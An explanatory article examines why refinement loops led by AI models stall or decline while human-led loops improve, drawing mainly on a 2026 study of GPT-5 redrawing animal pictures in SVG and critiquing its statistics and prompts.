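# Why results can get worse when one AI model writes the instructions for another, round after round

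## How a refinement loop works

In a refinement loop, someone reviews a piece of work, writes instructions for improving it, and gives both to an AI model, which produces a revised version. The cycle then repeats with the revised version. The model is usually a large language model, a program that is trained on very large amounts of text and answers a written request (a prompt) with text, including computer code.

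People can run the loop by typing each request themselves, or they can have a second model, or another call of the same one, write the requests so that the loop runs unattended. The unattended loop is cheaper and faster. But Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) reported in *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* that loops led by people got better from round to round, while loops led by models stalled or got worse, even though current models write fluently. Explaining this difference requires knowing what each part of the loop does.

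### One round

Suppose the goal is a picture of a sitting cat, and the job is to redraw it in code. The code is SVG, short for Scalable Vector Graphics. W3C's *Scalable Vector Graphics (SVG) 2* (2026) defines it as a language based on XML for describing two-dimensional graphics (W3C is a standards body for the web, and XML is a way of writing data as text between labelled tags). One line of an SVG file puts a circle of a certain size in a certain place, another line a triangle, and a browser turns the lines into a drawing. The cat's left ear might look like this:

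`<polygon points="150,190 180,60 240,150" fill="brown"/>`

Each pair of numbers gives a corner's distance from the left edge, then its distance from the top. The tip of the ear is at (180, 60), close to the top of the canvas.

The ears in the drawing are now too tall. Someone who can see both the reference picture and the drawing writes "make the ears smaller". A model receives the code and that sentence and returns new code, which moves the tip of one ear down to (185, 105), for example. The model may also have shifted the whiskers, which nobody asked for. Somebody then compares the old and new drawings with the reference picture and keeps the closer one. These steps make up one round, and a series of rounds on one piece of work is a chain.

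Each round has three roles. The *instructor* is the person or model that writes the instruction. The *generator* is the model that carries it out. The *selector* is the person or model that decides whether to keep the new version or return to the old one. A fourth role, the *evaluator*, is the person or model that scores the results from outside, and the scores never go back into the loop.

The cat comes from experiments by Hu and colleagues, who used ten reference pictures of animals. In their version of the loop, the generator never sees the reference picture. It gets the current code and the instruction, and is always told to keep the useful parts and change only what the instruction requires. Its only information about this particular cat therefore comes from the instructor's words and the existing drawing. The selector has no choice to make until round three, because there is no drawing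 at the start of round one, when the instructor works from the reference picture alone, and only one at the start of round two.

### The same round in symbols

Write x_t for the version of the work at the start of round t. Then:

- u_t = I(goal, x_t). The instructor I compares the goal with the current version and writes the instruction u_t.
- y_t = G(x_t, u_t). The generator G applies the instruction and produces a candidate y_t.
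- x_(t+1) = S(x_t, y_t). The selector S keeps one of the two, and the next round starts from it.

The selector normally has access to the goal too, but the third line omits it for brevity. The second line omits it because the generator doesn't have it. If the generator makes a mistake, the selector can reject the candidate immediately, or the instructor can include a repair in the next round's instructions. But the generator can't detect when the instructor misidentifies what is wrong with the cat, because it has no reference picture to compare against.

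The third line implies that if the selector ranked versions exactly as the evaluator does, the kept version could never score lower than the one before, because the selector would always take the better of the two. So when the kept version gets worse, either the selector and the evaluator rank versions differently, or the loop has no selector, in which case S always returns y_t, even when the revision is worse. Candidates, however, can get worse even with a perfect selector, and the evaluators in the cat experiments rated the new drawing from every round, including drawings that a selector later rejected.

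The generator is a model in every arrangement discussed here, but either a person or a model can give the instructions (I) and select which drawing to keep (S). If people do both, the loop is human-led. If a model fills only S, a person still decides what should change, but the model may discard a good revision or keep a bad one. If a model fills only I, the person can only choose between two drawings that the model's instructions have led to, and can't tell the model that the ears are wrong.

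When models fill both roles, the loop is AI-led, and no human judgement enters between the goal and the final drawing. If the same model fills both, it may miss the same problems in each. A model that overlooks the tall ears will not ask for shorter ones, and it has no reason to prefer a drawing with shorter ears.

When a model replaces a person, the information it works from can change too. In the main AI-led condition, the model read the drawing's SVG code, while people looked at the drawing. Hu and colleagues tested the effect of this difference separately because it could in principle explain a good deal about the results.

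### Gain, plateau and decline

Here are invented evaluator scores for four loops over five rounds, where higher is better.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop A | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Loop B | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Loop C | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Loop D | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Loop A shows a gain, loop B a plateau and loop C a decline. Loops B and C both fail to improve, but only C gets worse. The owner of loop B has wasted four rounds of computing but still has a drawing as good as the first, while the owner of loop C would have done better to stop after round one.

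A plateau and a decline also need different explanations. Useless instructions are enough to cause a plateau, but a decline requires something harmful that gets through any selection in the loop. Comparing only final scores hides this difference. B looks like a failure because it finishes a full point below A, even though B's score did not fall.

Loop D is harder to classify with the usual statistic. Hu and colleagues summarise a chain by the correlation r between round number and score, which runs from −1 (a perfect straight-line fall) to +1 (a perfect straight-line rise). Loop A has an r close to +1 and loop C has one close to −1. Loops B and D both have an r of exactly 0, even though loop D gained a good deal and then lost it all, because r measures only the straight-line trend. Real ratings are noisy, so researchers give a range of plausible values for r. When that range includes zero,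 the data cannot distinguish a plateau from a slight gain or a slight decline.

All of these shapes occur in practice. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, ran loops of twelve turns on ideas, code and mathematics. Some instructions were vague ("improve it") and some specific, but each stayed the same throughout a run, so none was based on the model's output. On hard mathematics problems, one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, improved from 6.9% correct answers to 40.5%. On coding tasks, the stronger models did best on the first turn, with a pass rate of 90% in one case, and often fell to nearly zero by the fourth. The coding test was harsh because after the first turn each model saw only its own last output and the short instruction, without the original task. Still, the same procedure produced a large gain in mathematics and a steep decline in coding, which is a reason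 to distrust any general claim that iteration helps or hurts.

Hu and colleagues use "performance collapse" for AI-led loops that decline and also for some that stay flat. "Collapse" fits a decline much better, and it is clearer to keep the word for a measured decline over rounds.

### What goes back into the loop

Three different things can return from one round to the next, and people often run them together: the work, the instructions, and training data.

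A refinement loop always passes the work on to the next round, since a revision needs something to revise. The loops of Javaji and colleagues passed on nothing else from earlier turns, but a loop can also pass on instructions. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model write an answer, comment on it and revise it, for at most four rounds. They added all earlier answers and comments to the prompt so that the model could avoid repeating its mistakes. In *Reflexion*, Shinn and colleagues (2023) had an agent (a model that takes actions, such as running code) write down what had gone wrong in one attempt and read its notes before the next.

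Both systems are now dated, but Self-Refine is a useful counterexample, because it shows that a loop in which models comment on their own work doesn't have to make results worse. On a task of writing a sentence that includes up to thirty given concepts, the average score rose from 29.0 to 49.7 in three rounds, with the largest gain in the first. However, the loops were short, and the revising model was given the task each time, unlike the generator that never sees the cat.

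A refinement loop doesn't change a model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model responds to a text. The model in round fifteen is the same as in round one, but it reads a different text. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "inference refinement", which improves answers while the parameters (another word for the weights) stay fixed, from "model optimization", which updates them. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise separates written feedback that a model uses while working on an answer from written feedback used for further training.

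A model's weights change only when somebody trains it on data, and the change affects everything the model does afterwards. Model collapse, the degradation of models trained repeatedly on model-written data, requires this training, so despite the similar name it cannot be what happens to the cat.

A single system can use more than one route. In *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, Yuan and Qian (2026) respond to each failure by rewriting the prompt and creating new practice examples. When the examples are used only to test candidate prompts, the weights don't change. They also tried using the examples in reinforcement learning, which does change the weights. They report improvements of 2 to 9 points in nine comparisons with fixed weights and 4 to 8 points in three with reinforcement learning.

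### Where people use such loops

The most familiar case is vibe coding, in which a person describes the software they want in ordinary language, lets a model write the code, and makes further requests for the model to revise it. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term in February 2025. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the practice, quotes his advice to "forget that the code even exists". It also cites the programmer Simon Willison, who said a month after Karpathy coined the term that someone who has reviewed, tested and understood the code is not vibe coding, even if a model wrote every line.

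*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha et al., 2026) notes that usage of the term has since loosened. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem et al., 2026), a review of 266 sources, therefore gives two definitions. The minimum definition is the description above, with no condition on how carefully the developer reads the code. The strict definition adds that the developer reads little or none of the code line by line and accepts or rejects the result mainly by how it behaves. The minimum definition is more useful here, though the human side of the cat experiments also meets the strict one, since people judged the drawing, not the code.

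In vibe coding, the developer is normally both instructor and selector. Siddeeq and colleagues describe a cycle of intent, generation, evaluation and refinement, in which the developer runs the program, sees an error message or a failed test, and uses it to write the next request. Their "evaluation" shapes the next step, so in the terms used above it is the work of the selector and the instructor. An evaluator in the stricter sense would be, for example, a customer who rates the finished program when no one passes the rating back into the loop.

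Automatic prompt improvement is a refinement loop that revises a model's instructions. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes the general method as changing those instructions while the model's weights stay fixed. In the version in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026), a model reads the examples that the current prompt got wrong and proposes new prompts. The prompt that produces the most right answers on a separate set of examples is kept.

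Agents can also brief other agents. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has described a research system in which a lead agent splits up a question and hands the parts to subagents that work in parallel. Willison quotes the company as saying that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. Early versions made mistakes that better prompts could address, such as starting fifty subagents for a simple query. This delegation becomes a refinement loop once the lead agent reads the subagents' results and sends out a corrected brief. The instructor is then a model, and so is the selector unless a person checks the results.

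## The experiment in which AI-written instructions made results worse

Hu and colleagues released their study as a preprint in February 2026 and later revised it. The first version describes 16 experiments with 604 participants, and the second describes 20 experiments with 737. Both versions reach the same conclusions, but several numbers changed, including an important one that changed by about a third.

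### Who took part and what they did

Eighteen of the 20 experiments produced drawings, and two collected ratings of them. In all eighteen, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the SVG code, and each chain ran for 15 rounds, with one of ten reference pictures as its target: a cat, dog, tiger, bird, elephant, penguin, shark, zebra, giraffe or panda. GPT-5 had also made the reference pictures.

The main human-led condition had 30 chains, three for each animal. Every participant worked on ten different chains, one round in each, so a drawing usually passed to a new person every round. From the third round on, participants first chose the better of two drawings and then wrote an instruction for improving it. Filling the 450 rounds required 45 people, but some left early, so 49 took part. They produced 448 usable drawings.

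In the main AI-led condition, calls to GPT-5 replaced the people, and the rest of the procedure stayed the same. Each call was separate. A model writing the instruction for round nine received the reference picture and the current drawing's code, but no record of rounds one to eight. The instructor also received the description written in round one, but only in round two. The 30 chains took 1,290 calls: 450 for instructions, 450 for drawings and 390 for choices between drawings.

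The participants came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for paid studies, and earned £10 an hour. All were born and living in the United Kingdom, spoke English as their first language and used a laptop with the Chrome browser. None of these criteria concerned programming or drawing, so the humans in the comparison were ordinary members of the public.

The main human-led condition had 49 people, so the total of 737 can give a wrong idea of how many people the main result is based on. That total includes the 120 who only rated drawings and 449 who took part in chains that mixed people and models.

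The remaining drawing experiments each changed one feature of the loop. One gave a whole chain to a single person. Others capped the length of the AI's instructions, removed the selection step, divided the roles of instructor and selector between people and models, changed what the model could see, had the selector also write feedback, or replaced GPT-5 with Claude or Gemini in both roles.

### How the drawings were scored

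The 120 evaluators rated how similar each drawing was to a reference picture shown next to it, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each evaluator was assigned one animal. There were 35 chains for every animal, and the evaluator rated five randomly chosen rounds from each chain. Each evaluator therefore rated 175 drawings, shown in random order, which gave 21,000 ratings in total.

The ratings measured how similar each drawing was to one reference picture. A charming cat in the wrong pose ought to score badly, and might score lower than a clumsy one with the right stripes. When ratings fall over the rounds, the drawings are getting further from the goal of matching the reference picture, but they aren't necessarily getting uglier.

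The ratings include drawings that a selector later rejected, so a falling average means that the candidates were getting worse. The average doesn't directly measure how good the kept version was, but the two are closely linked because the next instructor always started from the kept version.

### The main comparison

For most comparisons, Hu and colleagues averaged the ratings over three rounds at a time. In rounds 1 to 3, the human-led and AI-led drawings differed by only 0.06 points. In rounds 13 to 15, the human-led drawings scored 1.01 points higher. Ratings tended to rise from round to round in the human-led chains (correlation with round number +.25) and fall in the AI-led ones (−.23). The human-led ratings rose by 23.4%.

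So people improved the drawings, and GPT-5 made them worse. The AI-led result is a decline, not a plateau.

The differences are easier to judge next to the averages themselves, which have to be derived. In the first version, for example, human-led chains without a selection step ended at 2.331, and Hu and colleagues give this as 0.448 below the main human-led condition, which must therefore have ended at 2.779. AI-led chains without selection ended at 1.884, which was 0.058 above the main AI-led condition, so that one ended at 1.826. The difference between the two derived averages is 0.953, exactly the figure that the first version reports. The same arithmetic on the second version gives about 2.70 for the human-led chains and about 1.68 for the AI-led ones. (These are derived values, and rounding explains why they differ by 1.02 and not 1.01.)

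Both average scores are low. A model also rated the drawings, and its prompt labels a score of 1 "completely dissimilar", 2 "mostly dissimilar", 3 "slightly similar" and 4 "moderately similar". After fifteen rounds, the average human-led drawing was still below "slightly similar", and the average AI-led drawing was between "completely dissimilar" and "mostly dissimilar". The human-led loop did better but did not solve the task.

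The reference pictures would be hard for anyone to approximate with coloured shapes through written instructions. For example, a scoring guide that GPT-5 wrote for the cat picture in one of the control experiments mentions narrow dark stripes over a warm brown coat, an M-shaped mark on the forehead, amber eyes with vertical pupils, white whiskers and a soft shadow under the front paws.

An average of 1.68 is only 0.68 above the worst possible score, so the scores had little room to fall. If a drawing already looks nothing like the cat, further damage hardly changes its rating, so the measured decline may understate the real one. But the experiment provides little evidence about how either kind of loop behaves once the work is good.

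The figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of the final gap came from people improving and how much from GPT-5 getting worse. If the 23.4% compares the last three rounds with the first three, the human-led chains started at about 2.19 and the AI-led ones at about 2.13. The human-led chains then gained about half a point, and the AI-led ones lost a little under half a point. The same calculation with the first version's figures gives a similar gain but a loss of only about a quarter of a point. Somewhere between a quarter and a half of the gap therefore came from the AI-led chains getting worse, and the rest came from the human-led chains improving.

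### One person in place of many

About 45 people contributed to the human-led chains, while one model did all the instructing and selecting in the AI-led chains. Groups often do better than their individual members because one person notices what another has missed. The human-led chains might therefore have done better because many different contributors led them, not because those contributors were human, and a mix of different models might have the same advantage.

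Hu and colleagues tested this with ten new participants who worked alone. Each completed three whole chains, one after another, for 45 rounds in total. The ratings again rose over the rounds. In the first version the correlation was +.29 (95% range +.13 to +.44), against +.24 for the main human-led condition. One ordinary person is evidently enough to make the loop improve.

People in the same control worked through whole chains, so they could remember, for example, that the last attempt to fix the whiskers had spoiled the nose. People in the main human-led condition mostly lacked such memories because they took over drawings that others had worked on, yet their chains improved about as much. GPT-5's lack of memory between calls is therefore a poor explanation for its decline.

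Practice is another possible difference, since each person in the main condition did ten rounds and might have learned how to instruct the generator. Hu and colleagues report that performance did not change over these rounds.

But the control doesn't show what the people were doing right. Hu and colleagues conclude that improvement comes from "alignment with the task objective" rather than from social interaction. The result shows that social interaction isn't the source, but their alignment explanation is an interpretation that the experiment with single participants doesn't test.

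### What the model could see

In the main AI-led condition, GPT-5 received the reference as an image but the current drawing as code, while people saw both as images. Two control experiments removed this disadvantage. In one, GPT-5 received the rendered drawing without the code, as people did. In the other, it received both the rendered drawing and the code.

| Condition | Chains | Current drawing shown as | r, first version (95% range) | r, second version | Shape |
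|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-led | 30 | picture | +.24 (+.08 to +.39) | +.25 | gain |
| AI-led, main | 30 | code | −.35 (−.49 to −.18) | −.23 | decline |
| AI-led | 10 | picture | −.03 (−.17 to +.13) | −.01 | plateau |
| AI-led | 10 | code and picture | −.32 (−.45 to −.18) | −.32 | decline |

Results did not improve over the rounds with either change, and both conditions finished well below the human-led chains. The paper's first version reports shortfalls of 1.14 and 0.55 points, apparently for the picture-only condition and the condition with both, respectively. Hu and colleagues conclude that limited access to visual information does not explain the failure.

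This is right about the failure to improve, but not about the decline. When GPT-5 worked from the picture alone, the ratings stayed flat, while they rose when people gave the instructions. This is the fairest comparison in the study because people and the model had the same view of the drawing. Among the AI-led conditions, ratings declined measurably only in the two where the model could see the code.

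The data are too thin to conclude that reading the code causes the decline. The picture-only condition had ten chains, and its range of −.17 to +.13 is consistent with either a mild decline or a mild gain. Even on generous assumptions about the number of independent observations, the difference between −.01 and −.23 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference between −.01 and −.32 is clearer, but it compares only ten chains with ten others.

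Scores can also plateau at a low level, so a loop that holds steady isn't necessarily more useful than one that declines. If the two shortfalls are in the order given above, the picture-only chains ended lower than the chains with both views, even though they had no downward trend. In that case, they must have been poor from early on.

### How far the statistics can be trusted

Hu and colleagues say that each drawing received about three ratings and at least one. They also say that a stable estimate for a single picture would need five to ten. The totals suggest an average of four, with 21,000 ratings for 5,250 pictures, though 39 of these pictures were stand-ins for files that would not render, and the analysis leaves them out. The small number of ratings per drawing is not a serious problem for the main results, which rest on averages over many drawings, but it is too small to follow one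 chain closely and find the round at which it went wrong.

Hu and colleagues used one-sided tests. To compare two conditions, they pooled all the values, drew new samples from the pool 10,000 times, and counted how often chance alone produced a difference at least as large as the observed one in the same direction. A two-sided test, which also counts differences in the opposite direction, gives a p-value about twice as large. The main comparison would still be significant, because the first version gives p < .001 for the difference at the end. But a weaker result with p = .03 would rise to about .06, above the usual threshold of .05.

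The drawings in one chain depend on each other. Suppose that in round four GPT-5 asks for much more fur, the generator covers the cat's face with it, and no later instruction removes it. Rounds five to fifteen will then all score badly, and an analysis that treats every round as a separate observation will count one accident eleven times. The confidence ranges for the correlations treat rounds this way, because they come from resampling single pairs of round number and rating.

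Resampling whole chains is safer. This means drawing 30 chains at random from the original 30, with repeats allowed, keeping all the rounds of each chain together, recalculating the correlation, and repeating the process thousands of times. The resulting range of correlations will usually be wider.

The ranges in the first version are about as wide as 150 data points per condition would produce, one for each animal in each round. With 150 independent points, a correlation of −.23 has a range of about −.38 to −.07, which excludes zero. But if the links between rounds leave the equivalent of fewer than about 75 independent points, the range includes zero, and the main AI-led result would be consistent with a plateau. Differences between the animals have the opposite effect, because a picture that is hard to copy scores low in every round, which adds scatter without adding a trend. Only the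 raw data can show which effect is larger, and Hu and colleagues have made the data and their analysis scripts public.

The evidence for the gap between human-led and AI-led chains at the end is much stronger. In the first version, the difference is 0.953 and the effect size (Cohen's d, the difference divided by the typical spread of the values) is 2.17. This implies a spread of 0.44 points, which is far too small for single drawings with three or four ratings each, so the values compared must be averages for each animal, ten on each side. That is a small sample, but different animals belong to different chains, so the values don't have the problem just described. An ordinary two-sided test on these figures gives a p-value of roughly .0001.

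Both viewing controls and the experiments with Claude and Gemini had ten chains each, one for each animal. When an animal has three chains, the other two dilute the effect of one unlucky start, but when it has only one, that start determines the animal's result. These controls can show that a large human advantage persists under changed conditions, but they are weak evidence for "no decline" and about differences between AI-led conditions.

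The final gap hardly changed between the two versions of the study, going from 0.95 to 1.01. The correlation for the main AI-led condition weakened more, from −.35 to −.23, so it would be unwise to rely much on the exact strength of the decline.

### What the task leaves out

Hu and colleagues list several limitations of their study. Participants gave instructions only for the drawing they had chosen, whereas people at work often also say what was wrong with the version they rejected. Drawing in SVG is a simplified kind of coding, and they suggest websites or games as more realistic tests. They used a single model in each role and did not try teams of different models. Their chains run one step after another, while programmers often work in parallel. The study also covers only short interactions, so it does not show what happens to people who rely on such tools for a long time.

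The simplified task probably matters most to anyone who wants to apply the result to software. A program may crash or fail a test, which shows that something is wrong even if the instructor thinks otherwise. A drawing of a cat rarely gives such a signal, since fewer than 1% of the files failed to render, and someone still has to look at the drawing and judge it. The experiment therefore shows how the loops behave when the only feedback is someone's judgement.

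The result is also limited to one model, and a few alternatives to it, at the time of the runs. Most of the calls to GPT-5 took place between November 2025 and February 2026, with the model's default settings.

### Publication and related experiments

As of October 2026, the study by Hu and colleagues was still a preprint, and there was no sign that it had passed peer review. Ilia Sucholutsky, one of its two senior authors, lists it on his website without naming a journal or conference. It is also missing from Princeton University's (2026) overview of its researchers' AI-related work at that year's conference of the Cognitive Science Society, although two of the authors work at Princeton and the overview includes another paper by several members of the team. That omission is weak evidence, since the study may have been submitted elsewhere.

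Nobody seems to have published a replication or a detailed critique. Two other studies from 2026 come closest. Both had models revise SVG drawings in a loop, but neither had people as instructors.

One of them, *IntroSVG* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), used the same model. The paper mainly trains its own model to draw, criticise and revise, but it also tries the procedure on GPT-5 without extra training. GPT-5 drew a picture from a written description, looked at the rendered result, wrote a critique and revised the code, for three rounds. Most of the automatic scores improved slightly. FID, which measures how far a set of generated pictures is from a set of real ones (lower is better), fell from 35.87 to 32.68. A score for aesthetic quality rose from 4.607 to 4.626. The score for how well the picture matches the description rose from 0.276 to 0.286 in the first round, but had lost most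 of this gain by the third.

GPT-5 can improve SVG drawings by following its own instructions, at least a little and for a short time. This doesn't contradict the decline in the cat experiments. GPT-5 improved the drawings over three rounds, which is only as long as the first interval over which Hu and colleagues averaged their ratings. Those ratings decline over the next twelve rounds. Wang and colleagues also used a different goal, a sentence that the model received again with every revision, whereas the generator in the cat experiments never saw the goal. Finally, the scores Wang and colleagues reported came from automatic measures, which may reward changes that human evaluators would not notice.

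The other study suggests the opposite. In *Evaluating Constrained Iterative Refinement for Scalable Vector Graphics Generation with Off-the-Shelf VLMs*, Perlman, Beetham and colleagues (2026) tested two small models, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5. Each model received its own drawing as both code and a picture, and revised it for up to 10 or 20 steps, depending on the kind of editing allowed. One task was to copy a reference picture, as in the cat experiments.

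On this task, when the models could rewrite the whole file at every step, the drawings were about as close to the reference as those made in a single attempt. One similarity measure was the same (0.704) and another was slightly better. But the share of files that rendered fell from 63% to 11%, and the quality scores cover only the files that rendered. When the models could only add, change or remove one element at a time, more files rendered, but the similarity scores got worse.

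Perlman and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to connect a visible fault in the picture with the lines of code that cause it. This would fit GPT-5's plateau when it worked from the picture alone, but the parallel is loose. In the cat experiments, the instructor only had to say what looked wrong, and the generator had to find the code responsible. The same generator did this well enough when people wrote the instructions.

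## First view: models write poor instructions

Hu and colleagues blame the instructions for the failure. They say people notice what is wrong with the drawing and ask for a change, while GPT-5 describes the animal again. An accurate description can still be a poor instruction, because the generator has to decide which lines of code to edit.

Suppose the drawn cat has the right colours and pose, but its ears are too tall. Here is an invented example of a correction:

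> The ears are much too tall. Halve their height and leave everything else alone.

And here is an invented description of the same cat:

> A seated tabby cat faces the viewer. It has warm brown fur with narrow dark stripes, triangular ears with lighter insides, large amber eyes, a small pink nose, fine white whiskers and a soft shadow under its front paws.

Everything in the description fits both the reference picture and the faulty drawing, whose ears are triangular too, so it doesn't show that the ears are the problem. The generator may also rework the eyes, which were fine, because the description mentions them.

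In the notation used earlier, the instruction is u_t = I(goal, x_t), but a pure description depends only on the goal. The instructor would write the same thing whatever the drawing looked like, so a mistake in the drawing could never lead to a request to fix it.

When people wrote the instructions and GPT-5 only chose between drawings, the chains ended about as well as fully human-led ones. This is the best support for the view that models write poor instructions.

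This view explains a plateau more easily than a decline. An instruction that contains no correction should leave the drawing about as good as it was, so the missing correction alone wouldn't explain a decline. One possible cause is the generator's prompt, in which Hu and colleagues told it to create or edit the code "as detailed as possible". If the generator also receives a long description every round, it may change every part of the drawing each time, and each change can spoil something. Hu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

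A description also has some value, since the generator can learn about the amber eyes only from the instructor. Instructions that ignore the current work sometimes help too, as they did on hard mathematics in the loops studied by Javaji and colleagues.

### How the instructions differed

People's instructions averaged 17.7 words, while GPT-5's averaged 755 and covered texture, lighting, colour gradients and anatomy. The length of GPT-5's instructions had a standard deviation of 194 words, so even the shorter ones usually had more than 500.

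To compare meanings, Hu and colleagues turned each instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They averaged the embeddings for each animal and measured how alike the ten averages were, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. People's instructions scored .84 and GPT-5's .78, a difference that is statistically clear but not large. People used similar words for a cat and a zebra, such as "make", "body" and "head". GPT-5 used more words that suited one animal, such as "fur" for the cat and "tongue" for the dog.

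GPT-5 also used a larger share of descriptive words (adjectives and adverbs) than people did. Hu and colleagues identified these with a grammar-tagging program where one was available, and otherwise by spelling. The published spelling rule counts any word containing a "y" as an adjective, including "body". People used "body" a lot, so this mistake would raise their measured share of descriptive words and can't have created the difference.

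Another measure, topic entropy, shows how widely an instruction spreads over topics. A program reduced the embeddings to ten numerical "topics" and worked out what share of each instruction belonged to each topic. An instruction scores 0 if it falls entirely on one topic, 0.30 if it is split equally between two, and 1 if it is spread evenly over all ten. People's instructions scored higher than GPT-5's.

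Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that people explored more ways of fixing the drawing over the rounds. The measure doesn't quite show that, because it scores each instruction separately. Someone who asked about the ears fifteen times could score as high as someone who moved from the ears to the tail to the paws. The researchers also chose ten topics to match the ten animals, so a text full of cat words may be assigned mostly to one cat-like topic, while "make the head bigger" belongs to no animal in particular. Lower topic entropy may therefore partly repeat the finding that GPT-5 used more animal-specific words.

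Comparing instructions for the same animal comes closer to measuring repetition. Two human instructions for the same animal had an average similarity of .40. For GPT-5, the average was .64, .73 and .76 when instructions were capped at 10, 20 and 30 words. Length seems to contribute, since similarity rises with the cap. But the GPT-5 instructions capped at 10 words were shorter than the average human one and still resembled each other much more.

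This compares 49 people with one model. Different people notice different things, and one author who looks at the same picture again and again tends to repeat themselves. The participants who worked alone through whole chains would have been a fairer comparison, but the text analysis leaves them out.

All of these measures describe the instructions, not their effects. GPT-5 wrote differently from people and its chains did worse, but the measures don't show that the writing caused the worse results. Showing that requires changing the instructions while keeping everything else the same.

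### The test of length

Hu and colleagues changed one property of the instructions, their maximum length. They reran the AI-led chains with a limit of 10, 20 or 30 words per instruction, using 30 chains for each limit.

| Word limit | Correlation of rating with round number | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −.23 | −.31 to −.13 |
| 30 | −.19 | −.28 to −.10 |
| 20 | −.15 | −.24 to −.06 |
| 10 | −.20 | −.28 to −.10 |

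The ratings still fell over the rounds, by about the same amount. (As with the earlier correlations, these ranges are probably too narrow.) Length therefore can't be the main cause of the decline, which rules out the simple explanation that the generator has trouble following 755 words of instructions and would do better with 20.

It doesn't rule out the content of the instructions as a cause. Cut to fewer than ten words, the invented description above might become "Sitting brown tabby, amber eyes, striped legs, white whiskers". That is as short as a human instruction, but it still doesn't include the information that the ears are too tall, which the generator needs. The capped instructions still had a higher share of descriptive words than human instructions did.

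The word limit itself may also have done some harm. The published prompts make no exception for the first round, when the generator has only the instructor's words to work from. If the limit applied then too, GPT-5 had to describe a whole picture in under ten words. A better test would allow a full description in the first round and ask for short corrections after that.

### The prompt for the instructor

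The main objection to this view is that GPT-5 may have written descriptions because the prompt led it to. In round one, Hu and colleagues gave it the reference picture and the request "Please describe the picture you see in detail." Asking for a description is reasonable when no drawing exists yet. From round two onwards, the instructor's job is to improve a drawing, but the published prompt barely indicates that the task has changed.

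Every call began with background text listing several roles GPT-5 might play in the experiment. One was to describe an image. Another was to look at the original image and the chosen SVG code, and use words to help make the code more like the original. From round two on, GPT-5 then received the reference picture and the current code. The prompt didn't specify its current role or request differences, faults or changes, so GPT-5 had to work out its task from the materials.

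The background text states the goal, so GPT-5 had enough information to do the right thing. Its failure to do so is evidence of how it behaves by default, which matters to anyone who sets up a loop with a casual prompt, but it is much weaker evidence of how well GPT-5 can write corrections when clearly asked to.

Separate calls may add to the problem, since they leave the model with no record that it has already described the fur eight times. But the human-led chains showed that a lack of memory doesn't by itself stop the drawings from improving.

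The obvious remedy is a prompt such as "Compare the drawing with the reference, name the most important difference, and ask for one change." Nobody seems to have published a test of such a prompt in these chains. Hu and colleagues came closest, with an experiment based on a method called Feedback Descent. GPT-5 first wrote a scoring guide for each animal. Then, whenever the selector had a choice of drawings, it had to explain why the chosen one was better and how to improve it. The generator received these comments along with the usual instruction.

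The ratings stayed roughly flat (r = −.08, with a range of −.26 to +.09), and the final drawings scored 0.88 points below the human-led ones. These results are only weak evidence that asking for a diagnosis doesn't help. In both of the comments that Hu and colleagues published as examples, the selector wrote that the drawings had failed to display and chose the first one as a placeholder. It then filled the space for improvements with features of the target animal, such as amber eyes and narrow stripes for the cat, so the request for a diagnosis produced another description. Two examples can't show how often this happened. The instructor's prompt also stayed the same, so the generator still got the usual instruction along with the selector's comment.

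The original method worked better. In *Feedback Descent*, Lee, Boen and Finn (2025) had GPT-5-mini compare two rendered drawings, pick one and explain what to improve. The generator received all the comments so far. Some comments, for example, suggested adjusting the width of a line or connecting the legs to the body, like the corrections people wrote for the cat. After five rounds, they compared the refined drawings with ones made by direct prompting, for each combination of four subjects, five styles and two kinds of starting point. The refined drawings won every comparison in 32 of the 40 combinations and at least half in the others.

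So a model can write usable corrections to SVG drawings. However, a model also picked the winners, and the loop had been optimizing the drawings for a model's judgments. The goal was a style, such as stained glass, rather than a particular picture. Lee and colleagues do not show that people would see the same improvement, or that it would last for fifteen rounds.

Two changes to the cat experiments would settle much of this. The first is to show GPT-5 the rendered drawing and explicitly ask it for a correction. If its chains then improved as the human-led ones did, the original prompt was the problem. The second is to have a model rewrite people's corrections as full descriptions before the generator sees them. If those chains stopped improving, the form of the instruction would be a cause of the difference and not just correlated with it.

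### Skills written by people and by models

Coding agents offer another way to compare human and model instructions, because people now give them many written guides. The studies below mostly test guides written once, before the agent started work, so they can show whether models write worse instructions than people, but not whether model-written instructions get worse over rounds.

One kind of guide is an agent skill, a folder with instructions for a type of task and sometimes scripts or reference files. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks in areas such as science, finance and software, and used automatic tests to decide whether the agent succeeded. Skills supplied by contributors and checked by reviewers raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and agent program.

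For three of these combinations, the model also wrote skills for itself. In one session it studied the task and wrote a skill, having been told not to solve the task directly. In a fresh session, it then attempted the task with only that skill.

| Agent program and model | No skill | Model-written skill | Curated skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
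| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

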